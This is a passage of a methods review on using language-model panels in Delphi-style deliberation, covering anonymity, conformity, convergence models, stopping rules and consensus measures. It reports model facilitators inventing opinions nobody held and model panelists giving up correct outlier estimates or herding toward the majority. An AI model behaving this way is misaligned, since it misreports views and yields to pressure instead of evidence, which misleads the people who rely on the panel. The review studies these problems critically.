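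For the scenario with the weakest AI, the mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert's estimate was notably higher. It could not explain the difference because the panelists had not explained it. They had read the question differently, but this showed only in their private reasoning. In the rationales they submitted, they wrote vaguely of modest increases. The expert with the highest estimate had read the question correctly, but it then cut that estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier and should moderate.

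The GPT-5.1 panel also split four to one, but at least one member of the majority wrote out the calculation behind the lower figure. This time the dissenter kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. One case from each model isn't enough to show that the written calculation made the difference. Still, RAND's old rule that outliers must justify themselves before the next vote would have given the Opus dissenter a chance to state its reading. Rewording the question also worked. When the researchers made the intended meaning explicit, all ten panelists started within 6 percent of $550,000.

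Facilitators can also add opinions that nobody holds. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* lists unsupported opinions among the known risks of summaries that a model writes in its own words. A Delphi template can make this worse. If all five panelists support the car ban but the template still requires arguments for a lower rating, the model can most easily complete it by making some up, and the panelists would then respond to a disagreement that did not exist.

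### What the facilitator's instructions do to convergence

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared five discussion methods using the same simulated panel. GPT-4o-mini played all five members, whose personas included a sceptical verifier and a cautious bystander. They discussed 40 short news cases drawn from 20 Reuters reports. Each case had four separate cycles, covering causes, consequences, reactions and possible responses. In each cycle, the panelists first wrote alone and then could respond or revise in three more stages. The Delphi panels received anonymous feedback twice per cycle.

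In free discussion, the panelists could read all earlier responses and reply as they liked. The other methods were Delphi, policy Delphi, the nominal group technique and brainwriting. In the nominal group technique, people write down ideas alone before sharing and discussing them. In brainwriting, each person builds on an idea passed along by someone else.

To measure convergence, Jiang and colleagues built a tool called RIVER. It uses language models to split each panelist's text into single claims and to score the panelist's stance on each one, from 0 for rejection to 1 for strong support. The match between a claim *c* from one panelist and a claim *d* from another is

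$$m(c,d) = R(c,d)\,\bigl(1 - |\sigma(c) - \sigma(d)|\bigr)$$

Here *R* is how closely the two claims correspond in content, with any score below 0.75 counted as zero, and *σ* is the stance. If two panelists make the same claim, one with full support and one with a neutral stance of 0.5, the match is 0.5. RIVER finds the best match for each claim in the other panelist's text, then averages over all claims and all pairs of panelists. A score of 0 means the panelists share no claims, and 1 means they make the same claims with the same stance. In three datasets, the score's correlation with human-derived measures of shared content or agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. The 0.99 came from 16 cases that the researchers had selected for clear agreement or clear division.

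Jiang and colleagues ran each structured method in two settings. The "Framework" setting kept only the basic structure. For Delphi, the moderator compiled the panelists' points anonymously and merged near-duplicates, but was told not to rank anything, seek consensus or "manufacture disagreement". In the "Full" setting, they asked the moderator to report how many panelists had covered each point, the reasons for and against, rarely expressed views and unresolved uncertainties. They also told the moderator not to call the majority correct and the panelists not to treat frequency as truth.

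| Method | Shared claims, average over all stages | Before any exchange | End of cycle | Distinct claims, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.371 | 0.222 | 0.501 | 13.5 |
| Delphi, Framework | 0.497 | 0.378 | 0.620 | 10.9 |
| Delphi, Full | 0.275 | 0.260 | 0.285 | 14.9 |
| Policy Delphi, Framework | 0.486 | 0.357 | 0.600 | 10.6 |
| Policy Delphi, Full | 0.244 | 0.245 | 0.386 | 16.5 |

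On the overall average, the bare Delphi structure produced more shared claims than free discussion, while Delphi with its full instructions produced fewer, along with a wider range of claims. A study that reports only that it "used Delphi" therefore omits a detail that could determine whether its panel shares more or fewer claims than it would in free discussion. Rowe and Wright (1996) made a similar complaint about human studies, arguing that the evidence on Delphi conflicted because researchers had not specified the conditions under which they ran it. They treated feedback format as one possible cause of changes in judgment.

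The overall averages overstate the effect of the bare Delphi structure because they include the first stage of each cycle, before any panelist had read another's answer. At that stage, the bare Delphi panel already had an agreement score of 0.378, compared with 0.222 for the free-discussion panel. Feedback can't explain that difference, so it must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance. Between the first and last stages of a cycle, agreement rose by about the same amount in both panels, 0.242 under bare Delphi and 0.279 in free discussion.

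The effect of the full instructions is clearer. Over a cycle, the Full Delphi panel's score rose by only 0.025, and its number of distinct claims rose from 14.1 to 14.6, while the bare panel's fell from 12.3 to 8.6. An organiser can apparently preserve minority views by adding a few sentences to the prompts. However, the Full panel lost more of the original news. Its retention score at the end of a cycle was 0.55, against 0.71 for the bare panel.

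It is less clear that the extra claims were real minority views. The Full prompts asked for opposing reasons and uncertainties, which a model can usually supply even if no panelist raised them. Jiang and colleagues analysed what the panelists wrote but not what the moderators sent them, so we cannot tell from their results which views the moderator preserved and which it invented. The Framework version of the policy Delphi prompt guards against invention by letting the moderator leave a category, such as "opposition", empty.

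The Policy Delphi results also show why RIVER's score should not be read as agreement on a verdict. After the Full panel received its table of arguments for and against, the score dropped from 0.245 to 0.097, as one might hope from a method designed to bring out disagreement. By the end of the cycle it rose to 0.386, higher than for Full Delphi. But in the last stage, the panelists had to map which claims they accepted, rejected or disputed. Five panelists who list the same disputes will share many claims even if they would vote differently. The study also used one small model and one set of personas, and its panelists discussed the news without rating options, so the figures may not carry over to a moral panel.

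### Whether anonymity stops panelists deferring

Delphi differs from free discussion in more ways than anonymity. For example, its panelists answer simultaneously, which rules out the speaking-order effects that occur in moral debates between models. To isolate the effect of anonymity, a researcher has to change only the labels that identify panelists and keep everything else fixed.

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) anonymised the answers shown to agents in multi-agent debate. In their main experiment, five agents running the same model answered a question, then each read one other agent's full answer and responded again, with no facilitator or summary. The standard prompt labelled one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymised prompt presented both as opinions from agents, in random order, so that the agent could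 not tell from the labels which was its own.

Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where an agent's earlier answer differed from its peer's. Conformity is the share of those cases in which the agent switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeated its own. The two may not add up to 1, because the agent can also choose a third answer.

A gap between conformity and obstinacy is not necessarily a bias, since an agent may have had good reason to doubt its first answer. Choi and colleagues therefore modelled each agent as holding a certain amount of belief, *α*, in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds some weight, *w*, to the belief in it, and the agent then picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. This gives

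$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total belief after the update}}$$

The first bracket is the belief difference, or how much more the agent already believed the peer's answer than its own. The second is the identity bias, or the extra weight an answer gets just because it comes from the peer.

Suppose an agent starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 1 in its peer's, then adds 1 unit for its own answer and 5 for the peer's. The totals are now 4 and 6, so the agent will adopt the peer's answer 60 percent of the time and keep its own 40 percent, a gap of 0.2. If it had added 3 units to each, the totals would have been 6 and 4 and the gap −0.2. Identity bias accounts for the entire difference of 0.4. Choi and colleagues estimated this difference by subtracting the gap under the anonymised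 prompt from the gap under the standard one.

The clearest result came from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on medical questions from MMLU, a widely used test. With labels, an agent that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 percent, a gap of 0.024. The estimated bias favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions.

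The fall to almost zero is partly a result of the experiment's design. The agents were copies of one model, so when they disagreed, the model was no more likely to favour one answer than the other on a second look. Without labels, nothing in the set-up distinguished an agent's own answer from a peer's, so the theory predicts an average gap of zero. The 0.608 is more informative because it measures how strongly the labels alone had biased the choice. The result for Llama 3.1 8B on the same medical questions fits the prediction less well. Its gap without labels was −0.157, so these estimates may be noisy, or the agents may have favoured their own answers for some other reason.

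Removing the labels cut the rate at which a Qwen2.5-32B agent switched from a right answer to its peer's wrong one by 64 percent. The rate of switching from a wrong answer to its peer's right one fell by only 15 percent. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed across the models and question sets that Choi and colleagues compared. A possible explanation, based on their model, is that anonymity removes a distortion but adds no evidence, so among identical agents the expected probability of each answer stays the same from round to round.

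Ordinary Delphi anonymity would not have removed this bias, because it hides who gave the other answers but still lets each panelist identify its own. The standard prompt in this experiment was already anonymous in that sense, since it attributed the other opinion only to an unnamed agent, and the 0.608 gap still appeared. Similarly, the Opus panelist that lowered its ransom estimate was not told who had given the lower figures, but it could identify $575,000 as its own estimate and as the outlier.

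A Delphi organiser could copy the stronger form of anonymity by placing a panelist's earlier answer among the others without a label. The panelist would then choose between positions instead of revising its own, and could not explain why it had changed its answer. This design might also make less difference on a full panel than these figures suggest, because in a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated bias was smaller when an agent faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. On the medical questions, it was also smaller when the agents had different personas.

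Anonymity could hurt a panel's answers if it hid useful information about expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles for the medical questions. With labels, agents adopted the "Doctor" persona's answer in 52 percent of disagreements and the general "Assistant" persona's in 64 percent. Without labels, both rates fell by a third. Even with labels, the agents had not deferred to the doctor, and they had little reason to, because both personas scored about 80 percent when they worked alone. Anonymity could do more harm in a panel of different base models, some of them much better informed than others.

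The four sets of questions covered medicine, science, school mathematics and everyday common sense, and all had correct answers. A researcher could measure conformity and obstinacy the same way on moral dilemmas, because neither measure depends on those answers. But the finding that anonymity protected right answers more than it blocked corrections depends on an answer key. On a moral question, there would be no comparable way to tell whether a panelist who gave in had been talked out of a better position.

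## How answers converge and become a verdict

The organiser eventually has to stop the rounds and turn the revised ratings into a verdict. By then, the panel may have met a commonly used rule for consensus without anyone offering a new reason.

### A simple model of revision

In the simplest model, each panelist moves a fixed fraction *w* of the way from their own rating to the group mean:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = x_i^{(t)} + w\,\bigl(\bar{x}^{(t)} - x_i^{(t)}\bigr)$$

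Here $x_i^{(t)}$ is panelist *i*'s rating in round *t*, and $\bar{x}^{(t)}$ is the mean rating in that round. If *w* is 0, no ratings change, and if it is 1, every rating becomes the mean. Suppose five panelists rate the car ban 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6, and *w* is 0.5.

| | Ratings | Mean | Median | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 | 4.4 | 5 | 3 |
| After one revision | 3.2, 3.7, 4.7, 5.2, 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
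| After two revisions | 3.8, 4.05, 4.55, 4.8, 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.55 | 0.75 |

If the organiser defines consensus as an IQR of at most 1, this panel reaches it after two revisions, using only the group mean as feedback. If the panelists had to answer in whole numbers, the first revision would give 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the panel would reach consensus one round earlier.

Each revision multiplies every panelist's distance from the mean by 1 − *w*, so the IQR shrinks by the same factor. With *w* at 0.2, the panel would need five revisions. The mean stays at 4.4 because the upward and downward moves cancel out. The median, the usual Delphi verdict, falls from 5 to 4.55.

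Some panelists may yield more than others. Suppose the two low raters move 0.8 of the way to the mean and the other three move only 0.2. The ratings become 3.92, 4.12, 4.88, 5.68 and 5.68, and the mean rises from 4.4 to about 4.86 in one round. If everyone keeps moving by the same fractions, the panel eventually settles at about 5.21. In this model, a panelist's influence on the final answer is proportional to 1/*w*, where *w* is the fraction they move each round, so someone who moves 0.2 of the way counts four times as much as someone who moves 0.8. The verdict drifts toward whoever yields least, whether or not their reasons are better. An organiser who writes "stubborn" into one persona and "open-minded" into another may therefore be giving the stubborn one more influence over the verdict.

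This model is a special case of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compares it with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people also keep giving weight to their initial opinion and usually never reach consensus. If each panelist's new rating is always half their first rating plus half the current group mean, the first revision produces the ratings in the table, with an IQR of 1.5. The IQR stays at 1.5 in all later revisions.

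The two models therefore look identical until the second revision. If a panel revises only once, as those in *AI-Delphi* did, we cannot tell whether its members would have kept converging or stayed where they were.

### How language models revise

Groups of language models narrow their differences roughly as the DeGroot model predicts, but they often settle on a different opinion from the one it predicts. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 20 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent started for, against or neutral on a topic such as euthanasia, veganism or Bitcoin, then exchanged written messages with its neighbours in a network for 80 rounds, with no facilitator. The prompts told some agents to give their own opinion 80 percent of the weight and told others to give theirs 60 percent.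 A separate model scored the stance of each message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the scores fell almost exponentially, from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The speed of convergence across experiments also matched the theory. However, the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether agents would finish for, against or neutral only 32 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing. Agents who began in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards supporting veganism. Some of the agreement came from the instructions. When the prompts left out the numerical weights, the final standard deviation was 0.165 instead of 0.083.

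*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* represents this kind of drift with a bias term that pushes every agent in the same direction. If every panelist in the first example also moved up by 0.3 points at each revision, the IQR would still fall to 0.75 after two revisions, but the mean would rise from 4.4 to 5.0. An organiser who tracked only the spread would miss this shift. The risk seems greatest when one base model plays every panelist.

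Part of the drift may come from putting opinions into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how an opinion changes when one agent expresses it in text and another reads it. Llama shifted opinions downward, while the GPT models exaggerated them in both directions. When agents yielded easily, lopsided distortions built up over the rounds into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents that stayed anchored to their first opinions were much less affected.

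Base models also differ in how they respond to their peers. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 followed both the DeGroot and the Friedkin–Johnsen models closely, while Mistral Large fitted them worst, possibly because its agents were more easily influenced. The researchers showed agents their initial opinions only in the Friedkin–Johnsen condition, so whether a simulated panelist stays close to its first answer may depend partly on whether the software shows it that answer again.

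### Why discussion may not improve the answer

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, convergence does not usually lead toward the right answer. The proof uses the model of belief from the same researchers' test of anonymous labels, except that every answer an agent reads, including its own, adds exactly one unit.

Suppose an agent has 5 units of belief, 3 of them in the correct answer, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It reads five answers from a group whose members all hold the same beliefs. On average, three of the five will be correct, so the agent can expect to have 6 of its 10 units on the correct answer, which is still 60 percent. In general, if the agent starts with *A* units and a share *p* of them is on the correct answer, then after reading *n* answers its expected share is

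$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The martingale result depends on two conditions. Agents must count every answer equally, however good the reasoning behind it, and each agent's belief in the correct answer must equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical models that all read one another meet the second condition.

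A martingale can still produce convergence. If four of the five answers are correct, the agent's belief rises to 70 percent, and if only two are correct, it falls to 50 percent. Each group tends to reinforce its early answers. Across many groups, the average belief in the correct answer stays at 60 percent, but the groups' beliefs diverge, and members of the same group agree more often, on average, than they did at the start.

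Choi and colleagues compared several forms of debate with a simple majority vote on the first answers, using five copies of a model and seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 76.9 percent of the time on average, while the best form of debate scored 73.8 percent after two rounds and 70.5 percent after five. Voting also did better for Llama 3.1 8B, at 72.4 percent against 69.9 percent for the best debate.

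The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat, as the theorem predicts. Group accuracy can still fall, because discussion tends to make the agents' mistakes more alike. Debate beat voting in some comparisons. With medical personas, it reached 84.2 percent against 82.4 percent for voting. With Llama, it did up to 4 points better on questions about which chatbot response people preferred, the closest of the seven question sets to a value judgment.

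### What could make discussion help

Discussion can raise expected accuracy if something biases the revisions toward the correct answer. Choi and colleagues first showed this by making agents keep any correct answer once they had given it. On questions of formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 percent. An organiser can't use this method without already knowing the answers.

They then tried two rules that need no answer key. Agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority under the first rule, and adopted the majority answer 30 percent of the time under the second. Both rules raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76 percent, slightly below the 76.9 percent it achieved by voting without debate. Both rules in effect make agents herd, which works when the majority is usually right, but nobody can check whether it is on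 a moral question.

A more promising way to tilt agents toward the correct answer is to have them judge the arguments they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added this step to the theory and called it private critique. Suppose the agent in the earlier example also adds 2 units of belief based on its own assessment of the arguments. If it puts 1.2 of them on the correct answer, its expected belief in that answer stays at 60 percent. If it puts 1.5 there, its expected belief rises to 7.5 units out of 12, or 62.5 percent.

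The benefit shrinks with each round because the agent adds the same amount of critique to a growing stock of belief. As the agents read increasingly similar material, their answers also become more correlated, which reduces the effective size of the panel. Liu and colleagues argue that these two effects explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. They trained models to compare conflicting solutions to mathematics problems and report that this improved later debates.

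Discussion can also fail because nobody raises the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split debate's net gain over voting into three parts:

- cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, and debate recovered the right answer
- cases where nobody was right at first, and debate produced the right answer
- cases where the majority was right and debate spoiled it, which count as a loss

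In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a panel's first vote gets 70 right. On another 15, only a minority of the panel has the right answer, and on the last 15 nobody does. If debate recovers 6 of the minority answers, finds no new ones and overturns 3 correct majorities, the panel gains 3 questions. If debate overturns 8 correct majorities instead, the panel loses 2. A Delphi study that reports only final accuracy doesn't show how many answers debate corrected and how many it spoiled.

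In tests on the small model Qwen3-4B, Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary debate averaged 74.8 percent across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote among 20 separate answers. More than three-quarters of that gain came from one set of 60 morality questions, where voting scored 30 percent and debate 50 percent. This is encouraging for moral panels, but the difference is only 12 questions, and all the questions had an answer key. The older, smaller Qwen2.5-3B showed no such gain.

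In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing conditions. They started each debate with deliberately varied answers and trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They report that these changes beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. Varied answers make it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer, and if the confidence scores track accuracy, they can move later revisions toward that answer.

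In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the martingale result with another theorem, which says that one well-supported correct answer is enough for discussion to help. They argue that agents should discuss a question only when such an answer is likely to be available. In their design, a leading agent first answers alone and consults others only if it seems unsure.

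All of these gains were on questions with known answers, which researchers could use to train or select for better revisions. The organiser of a moral panel has no known answers to check revisions against.

### A test on forecasting questions

Forecasts are a useful intermediate case because the outcomes are unknown when the panel responds but become known later. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended. In groups of three, each model gave a probability, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised its own forecast once. No facilitator summarised the forecasts. The group's answer was the median.

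Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others used three copies of one of these models. In half the conditions, all three members received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part. Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. In the table, *p* is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if discussion had no effect.

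| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Different models with shared information improved by about 4 percent, equivalent to raising the typical probability they gave the actual outcome from about 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Copies of one model did not improve, which fits the martingale result, since identical agents come closest to meeting its conditions.

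The evidence for even this small gain is not strong. Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and a standard adjustment would require a *p* below 0.0125. The gain probably did not come from pooling useful facts, because the background information had not improved the models' first forecasts. A second look alone does not seem to produce the gain either, since the copies also had one.

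Averaging could still explain some of the improvement. When panelists move toward the group mean, the median does too, as in the car-ban example. A less extreme forecast can score better even if panelists exchange no reasons. Comparing the revised median with the plain mean of the first three forecasts would help test this.

### When to stop

Organisers of human panels use several stopping rules and often don't say which one they used. Of the 287 health studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 30 percent stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23 percent when the panel reached consensus, and 9 percent when answers became stable. The rule was unclear in 46 percent. Only 36 percent stated that they had defined consensus in advance.

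| Rule | Rounds end when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | The planned number is complete | Answers may still be moving |
| Stability | Answers stop changing | A stable answer can be wrong |
| IQR | The middle half of ratings is narrow enough | Averaging alone can satisfy it |
| Percentage agreement | Enough panelists give similar answers | The result depends on which answers count as similar |

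Stopping at agreement is risky with language models because they agree quickly. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), debates that ended as soon as all agents agreed averaged 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject. The agents had agreed on 88 to 98 percent of questions by the final round, and the stopping rule accepted every unanimous answer, including the wrong ones.

Running more rounds doesn't necessarily expose those errors. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) examined 651 cases in which models judging the relevance of search results agreed in the first round but were made to continue to the fifth. The agreement survived in 96 percent of cases, and the share of false agreements went from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. Stability is a useful sign that a panel has settled, but it is weak evidence that the panel is right.

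Fixing the number of rounds, as *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* did, at least removes the temptation to keep going until the panel agrees. Stopping once ratings are stable does too, and it also allows the panel to end in disagreement. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) used stability with a human Delphi panel specifically to avoid forcing a consensus. It reported a "stable plurality" when ratings had stopped changing but the IQR was above 1.

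They tested for stability with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether people's paired answers from two rounds shifted in one direction. This test would be a poor choice for a panel of five, because the result could not reach the usual 5 percent significance level even if all five panelists moved the same way. The panel would always be judged stable. The test can also miss convergence on larger panels. In the car-ban example, two panelists moved up and three moved down, so the test would show almost no overall shift even though the IQR halved.

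Counting how many panelists changed their answers is simpler and more revealing than comparing group statistics. *HCP-MAD* (2026) tracks two debating agents individually and stops if they repeatedly swap answers or if each keeps its own. A swap leaves the group's median and IQR unchanged, so anyone checking only those statistics would mistake it for stability.

Simulated panels can also be rerun from the beginning as a check, which is rarely practical with people. In the martingale model, each group settles on an answer, but different groups settle on different answers, so a verdict that is stable within one run may change in the next.

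### What counts as consensus

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes agreement with a proposal from agreement among panelists, two meanings of consensus that studies often blur. If all five panelists rate the car ban 1, they agree completely with one another but reject the proposal. An IQR measures only agreement among panelists. Percentage agreement usually measures support for the proposal, because it counts the people who chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

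The rule that an IQR of at most 1 shows consensus has weak support in the sources cited for it. Kirschbaum, Barnett and Cross (2019), in *Q sample construction*, used the rule to select statements about codeine dependence with a panel of addiction experts, and traced its origins. Some researchers had justified it by citing studies that actually used the interquartile deviation, which is half the IQR. Others cited Linstone and Turoff's book, which mentions only an IQR of no more than 2 on a ten-point scale. Kirschbaum and colleagues still kept the rule for their five-point scale, where an IQR of 1 covers a quarter of the range from lowest to highest rating. On the seven-point scale in the car-ban example, it covers a sixth, so the rule is stricter there.

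On a panel of five, the IQR also leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. Ratings of 1, 5, 5, 5 and 6 have an IQR of 0, even though one panelist strongly opposes the ban.

Percentage agreement is the most common measure, appearing in 81 percent of the studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*. The cut-off is usually 70, 75 or 80 percent, but *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites a review in which it ranged from 20 to 100 percent. A panel can meet a percentage rule or an IQR rule without meeting the other. If ratings of 5 or more count as support, 60 percent of the panel in the first example supports the ban at the start. After two revisions, the ratings round to 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Support is still 60 percent, so the panel fails a 70 percent rule even though it now meets the IQR rule. One more revision would lower support to 40 percent, because another panelist's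 rating would round to 4.

Some studies with human panels also limit how many panelists may strongly disagree. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80 percent of panelists to agree and fewer than 10 percent to disagree strongly. On a panel of five, one strong objection is 20 percent, so this rule gives every panelist a veto. That may be too strict for routine decisions, but it seems reasonable when the verdict will be called a "consensus".

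The organiser should choose the consensus rule before seeing any ratings and keep it out of the feedback. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes an experiment in which human panelists were more likely to move toward the group when its reported agreement was above 75 percent. Telling panelists that they are close to consensus may therefore help bring it about.

### Combining the answers

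Suppose five panelists rate the car ban 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7. The mean is 4.6, just above the neutral point, which suggests lukewarm support, although no panelist is lukewarm. The median is 7, which suggests strong support, and a majority vote approves the ban by three to two. The most important finding is the split, but neither the median nor the bare result of the vote shows that two of the five panelists are as strongly opposed as the scale allows.

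More rounds could erase the disagreement. If every panelist moves halfway to the mean each time, the IQR falls from 6 to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. After three revisions, the ratings are 4.15, 4.15, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9. By the IQR rule, the panel now has a consensus on mild support, a view nobody held at the start.

The median and the majority also depend heavily on who is on a divided panel. If the organiser replaced one supporter with another opponent, the median would drop from 7 to 1 and the vote would reverse, while the mean would fall only from 4.6 to 3.4. A three-to-two verdict from a simulated panel may therefore reflect the organiser's choice of experts more than the merits of the car ban.

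One extreme answer hardly affects the median, and using the median doesn't require assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. The mean makes more sense for quantities such as costs or dates, where the distances between answers are meaningful. Using the mean for moral ratings requires assuming that one panelist's strong objection cancels another's strong support, which is hard to defend.

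Ranking several options can reveal compromises that rating a single proposal cannot. Suppose two panelists want a full ban, two want no ban, and one wants a ban at rush hour only. Counting only first choices produces a tie between the full ban and no ban. If the four panelists who prefer those options all rank the rush-hour ban second, it wins on average rank.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven decision rules on questions with known answers. Three personas played by Llama 3 8B discussed each question openly. One rule required agreement from more than half the group, another from more than 66 percent, and a third from everyone. Under the other four, each persona cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many answers as it liked, or divided 25 points among the answers.

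Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases, because the agents often approved every answer. Organisers who want to learn which answers the agents prefer should therefore require them to choose one or rank them all.

Voting averaged 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks, but nearly all of that advantage came from two of the three sets of questions. On knowledge tests, consensus averaged 2.8 points higher. Groups using consensus rules needed only 1.42 rounds on average, another sign of how readily these models agree. On one set of questions, longer discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy.

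The better decision rule may depend on the base model. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that voting worked better for models with about 8 billion parameters, while requiring a shared conclusion generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more. Small models tended to adopt an early or dominant argument even when it was flawed.

Another approach is to give more reliable panelists more weight. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, had eight models rate the moral acceptability of 42,501 everyday dilemmas under five moral theories, without discussion. Their algorithm makes an initial guess about which acts are acceptable, estimates how consistently each model's scores fit that guess, and then revises the guess, giving more weight to the more consistent models. It repeats the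 last two steps until the results settle.

Without an answer key, the algorithm can estimate a model's reliability only from how well its scores fit the group's pattern. If most of the models share a bias, the algorithm will treat that bias as reliable and the lone exception as noise. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence, not correctness, and they distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding. But they also adjusted models that strayed far from the collective opinion to bring them closer. That would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to discover where moral views differ.

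### Reporting disagreement

Human Delphi studies offer a good model for reporting items on which the panel never agrees. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set its consensus threshold at 85 percent because its panel was small. Items with 70 to 85 percent agreement went to another vote in the third round, and any that still fell short stayed in the results as areas of divergence.

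A simulated panel should report at least as much. For the ratings 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7, it should report that three panelists strongly supported the ban and two strongly opposed it, and name the personas and base models on each side. It should also give each side's best reason and note whether the other side answered it. If the panelists disagreed because they read the question differently, as in the ransomware exercise, the organiser should reword the question and start again.

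The report should show each panelist's rating from every round. A panel that moves from 1, 1, 7, 7, 7 to 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 ends with the same median and IQR as one that started at 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and stayed there, though their histories are very different. When a dissenter changes position, the report should quote the reason given and note whether it responds to an argument or only to the group's rating.

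Readers of human studies also need to know how many people remained in each round. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline for reporting consensus methods in biomedicine, was itself developed through a Delphi exercise and reports that 58, 54 and 51 panelists completed the three rounds. People with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would make the panel look more united than it was at the start. Simulated panelists don't drop out, but a dissenter who gives in to the majority has the same effect on the final numbers.

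## Herding and sycophantic drift across rounds

A dissenter may adopt the majority view because of a good argument or only because of the median, and the final ratings look the same either way. To tell which, a researcher has to vary what the panelists see and compare how they revise their ratings. Critics raised this problem with human Delphi panels in the 1970s, and researchers can still adapt some experiments from that period to test simulated panels.

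### False feedback on human panels

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, argued that the consensus Delphi produces is group suggestion. Sackman counted agreement as authentic only if people reached it by learning from new information and opposing arguments, rather than mainly through "bandwagon statistical feedback". Panelists know that the organiser will publish the median as the best estimate, so seeing it is much like seeing the correct answer. They also know that holding out may mean another tedious round for everyone.

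Sackman compared Delphi to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three who heard one another's estimates. By the third group session, their estimates had converged. Delphi panels converge over a similar number of rounds, and Sackman concluded that the cause was the same. The comparison shows that people can converge without any evidence, but not that Delphi panelists do, since people who exchange good evidence also converge. Daye (2018) concluded more narrowly that convergence does not justify claiming consensus in Delphi as organisations now mostly use it.

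A more direct test is to give the panel false feedback. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, asked people to rate the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project. After the first round, the researchers altered the reported ratings for the goal of keeping costs down so that the mean appeared quite different. The panel saw no written comments at that stage. In the second round, a number of people moved toward the false mean. By the third, the ratings were much as they had been at the start, but they stayed slightly lower for the rest of the study.

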